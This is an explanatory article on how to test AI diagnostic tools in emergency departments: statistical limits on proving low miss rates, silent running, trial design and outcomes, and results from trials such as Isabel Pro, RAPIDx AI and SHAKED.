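A system can miss no dangerous cases in a study and still have a true miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is r, the chance that it misses none of n dangerous cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of the margin of error. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

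| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, with none missed | Patients needed if 5% have a dangerous condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | 1,200 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 60,000 |

The *Science* study included 76 emergency patients. Even if all of them had had a dangerous condition and o1 had missed none, its true miss rate could still have been 3.9%.

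These are minimum numbers. If the system missed a single case, the researchers would need about 470 dangerous cases, or some 9,500 patients, to rule out a miss rate of 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. Catching all of 300 heart attacks would be little evidence of how often the system misses strokes, and if only 60 of the patients were over 80, the miss rate in that group could be 5%.

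It takes fewer patients to reject a system than to show that it is safe. If a system misses 10 of 50 dangerous cases, its true miss rate is almost certainly at least 10%. Benchmarks and simulated patients are therefore better for ruling out bad systems than for showing that a good one is safe.

Every system will miss something, so a study needs a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller. The plan was to enroll 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But about 16 cases were expected even if the drug was harmless, so the study also included similar patients who did not take it.

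Emergency departments initially miss at least 10% of cases of most major dangerous diseases other than heart attacks. If an AI system halved the miss rate from 10% to 5%, a trial would need about 430 dangerous cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 5% of patients have a dangerous condition, the trial would need about 17,000 patients in total. It would need more if researchers assigned whole hospitals to each group, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Trials of this size are possible. *Rapid Acute Coronary Syndrome Evaluation Over One Hour With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2024), a trial of a faster blood-test protocol, enrolled 32,609 patients at nine American emergency departments.

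### From silent running to a randomized trial

Once a system has passed tests on stored and simulated cases, a hospital can run it silently. The system receives patients' data in real time, and researchers record its advice without showing it to staff. They later compare the advice with what happened to the patients. Silent running reveals problems that don't show up in tidy case files, such as blood results that arrive late or a system that raises an alarm for every third patient. It also covers patients who go home, provided someone follows them up.

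Some early studies came close to this. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* compared the chatbot with the physicians on taking a history, suggesting diagnoses, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The 32 patients, seen in early 2024, received their usual care during the study. The sample was far too small to measure safety, but it included ordinary walk-in patients.

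Researchers must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden system flags a torn aorta in someone who is about to leave. Staying silent would be hard to defend, so a physician outside the treating team could review such alarms immediately and intervene when one looks right. The researchers could then count each of these cases as a miss that the system might have prevented.

Running the system silently, with its advice hidden from doctors, can't show how they respond to that advice. The next step is to let a few doctors see it under supervision and record how often they open it, follow it and overrule it. A randomized trial is worth its cost only after that. Researchers usually randomize hospitals or periods of time rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has used the system for one patient may think differently about the next. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually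 gets the system, in random order.

A trial should count several outcomes, since each can mislead by itself:

| Outcome | Why count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conditions missed at the visit and found within 30 days | The most direct measure of safety | Researchers must look for deaths at home and visits to other hospitals |
| Unplanned returns | May reveal a missed disease or poor advice | Some patients return because a doctor rightly told them to if they got worse |
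| Delayed intensive care, such as a transfer from a ward within 24 hours | Shows that staff underestimated how sick the patient was | Very rare, so small trials see almost none |
| Tests per patient | Reveals over-testing | A fall is good only if misses do not rise |
| Time to treatment | Matters in heart attacks, strokes and sepsis | Faster care for flagged patients may slow it for everyone else |

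The people who judge these outcomes should not know which patients had AI-assisted care. Otherwise, their opinion of AI could affect whether they call something a miss.

### What trials in emergency departments have found

The first randomized trial of a general diagnostic aid in emergency medicine found no benefit. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested Isabel Pro, an older program that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without it. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The researchers counted a bad outcome if a patient died, needed unscheduled care or got a different diagnosis within 14 days, or if a patient on a ward unexpectedly needed intensive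 care in the first 24 hours.

The rate of bad outcomes was 18% both with and without the program. The margin of error ran from 29% lower odds with the program to 30% higher, so a modest benefit or harm is possible. Only five patients died and one needed unexpected intensive care, which is too few to compare.

In a review of earlier studies, Isabel Pro's suggestions included the right diagnosis 89% of the time. Study nurses reminded the doctors to consult the program, and the doctors skipped it for only 40 of 559 patients, so low use does not explain the failure. Hautz and colleagues point out that a written case contains all the relevant information, so the only possible mistake is in the reasoning. In a real department, a doctor may also fail to ask the right question or be interrupted by another patient. A senior doctor also discussed every case and may have caught many of the errors that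 the program could have prevented. The program was supposed to broaden doctors' thinking, but 79% of patients in the Isabel group left with no alternative diagnosis on record, compared with 78% of the others.

RAPIDx AI, a larger Australian trial, tested software that interprets raised troponin levels. Chance decided which six of 12 emergency departments in South Australia would use it. The software estimated whether a patient had the classic kind of heart attack, in which a fatty deposit in an artery ruptures, or some other heart injury, and recommended treatment. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), the results were:

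| | With AI | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death from heart disease, heart attack or unplanned return to hospital for heart disease within six months, in patients with raised troponin | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| Angiography in patients whom the software did not classify as having a classic heart attack | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Statins for patients whom it did | 82% | 68% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days, in patients sent straight home | 0.86% | 1.1% |

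In the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), doctors with the software did fewer angiograms of doubtful value and prescribed more of the recommended drugs, but patients did about equally well over six months. The margin of error runs from a 14% reduction in the risk to a 14% increase. Avoiding needless angiograms is still a real benefit, and a study of diagnostic accuracy would not have measured it.

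The first two trials tested tools that were not LLMs. In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial at one large hospital of SHAKED, which combines several LLMs. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results. The trial included 1,138 patients across two parallel emergency units, one of which had the tool for four weeks. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

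Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with every additional hour. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil blames fatigue, which is a plausible explanation for the decline within shifts but does not explain the decline from week to week. Some doctors may have tried the tool out of curiosity and found that it rarely told them anything new. Doctors were more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation, so they evidently found it worth the effort for some patients.

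The researchers detected no adverse events. By the rule of three, even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the tool, the true rate could have been as high as one in 380. A trial this small is therefore not enough to establish that a tool is safe, though it can show whether doctors use it.

Some narrower tools have done better. In a before-and-after study by Taylor and colleagues, nurses with an AI triage tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately (reported in Cheng, 2026, *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*). In a randomized trial by Lin and colleagues, AI reading of ECGs shortened the time until doctors reopened a blocked artery (reported in 2 Minute Medicine, *Artificial intelligence-assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door-to-balloon time in patients*).

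### Do trials cost lives by delaying useful tools?

Waiting for a trial harms patients if the tool works. Ashour and El-Banna project that AI-assisted triage would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits. At a department with 50,000 visits a year, a year's delay would mean 60 to 190 more misses. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, cites a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients by Dean and colleagues in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. If a new tool worked as well, some patients would die avoidably while a hospital waited for perfect evidence.

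But nobody knows in advance which tools are like that one. Isabel Pro also looked promising, and a hospital that bought it because of its 89% would have spent money and doctors' time for no measurable gain. Tools can also do harm by sending sick patients home or taking up scanner time with healthy ones. Even Brodeur and colleagues, whose results are among the most favorable to AI, wrote of an "urgent need for prospective trials", in a passage that MedicalBrief quotes.

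When the RAPIDx AI researchers left out 165 patients whose heart attacks were obvious on the ECG, the risk of a heart attack or death from heart disease was 19% lower with the software (margin of error 1% to 34% lower), according to Medicom's *RAPIDxAI*. This was an exploratory analysis with a narrower outcome than the main one, and researchers who try several such analyses will often find one that looks good by chance. The result justifies another trial in patients without an obvious heart attack on the ECG, but not installing the software everywhere.

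A trial need not delay a tool much. RAPIDx AI enrolled 14,131 patients in under nine months. Hospital groups usually have to install software and train staff one site at a time, so they can randomize the order and compare sites that have the tool with sites still waiting for it. This would delay the tool for few patients. Riskier tools should also require more evidence. A reminder to check blood sugar in patients who take insulin needs much less testing than a system that tells people to stay at home.

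A more awkward problem is that LLMs change faster than trials finish. The model in the *Science* study's emergency experiment was 16 months old when the results appeared, and few hospitals would want to freeze a system for a whole trial. Researchers could instead allow updates during the trial if each new version first stays within preset limits on misses and false alarms in a silent run on recent patients. The trial would then measure the effect of a regularly updated system, which is what the hospital would be buying.
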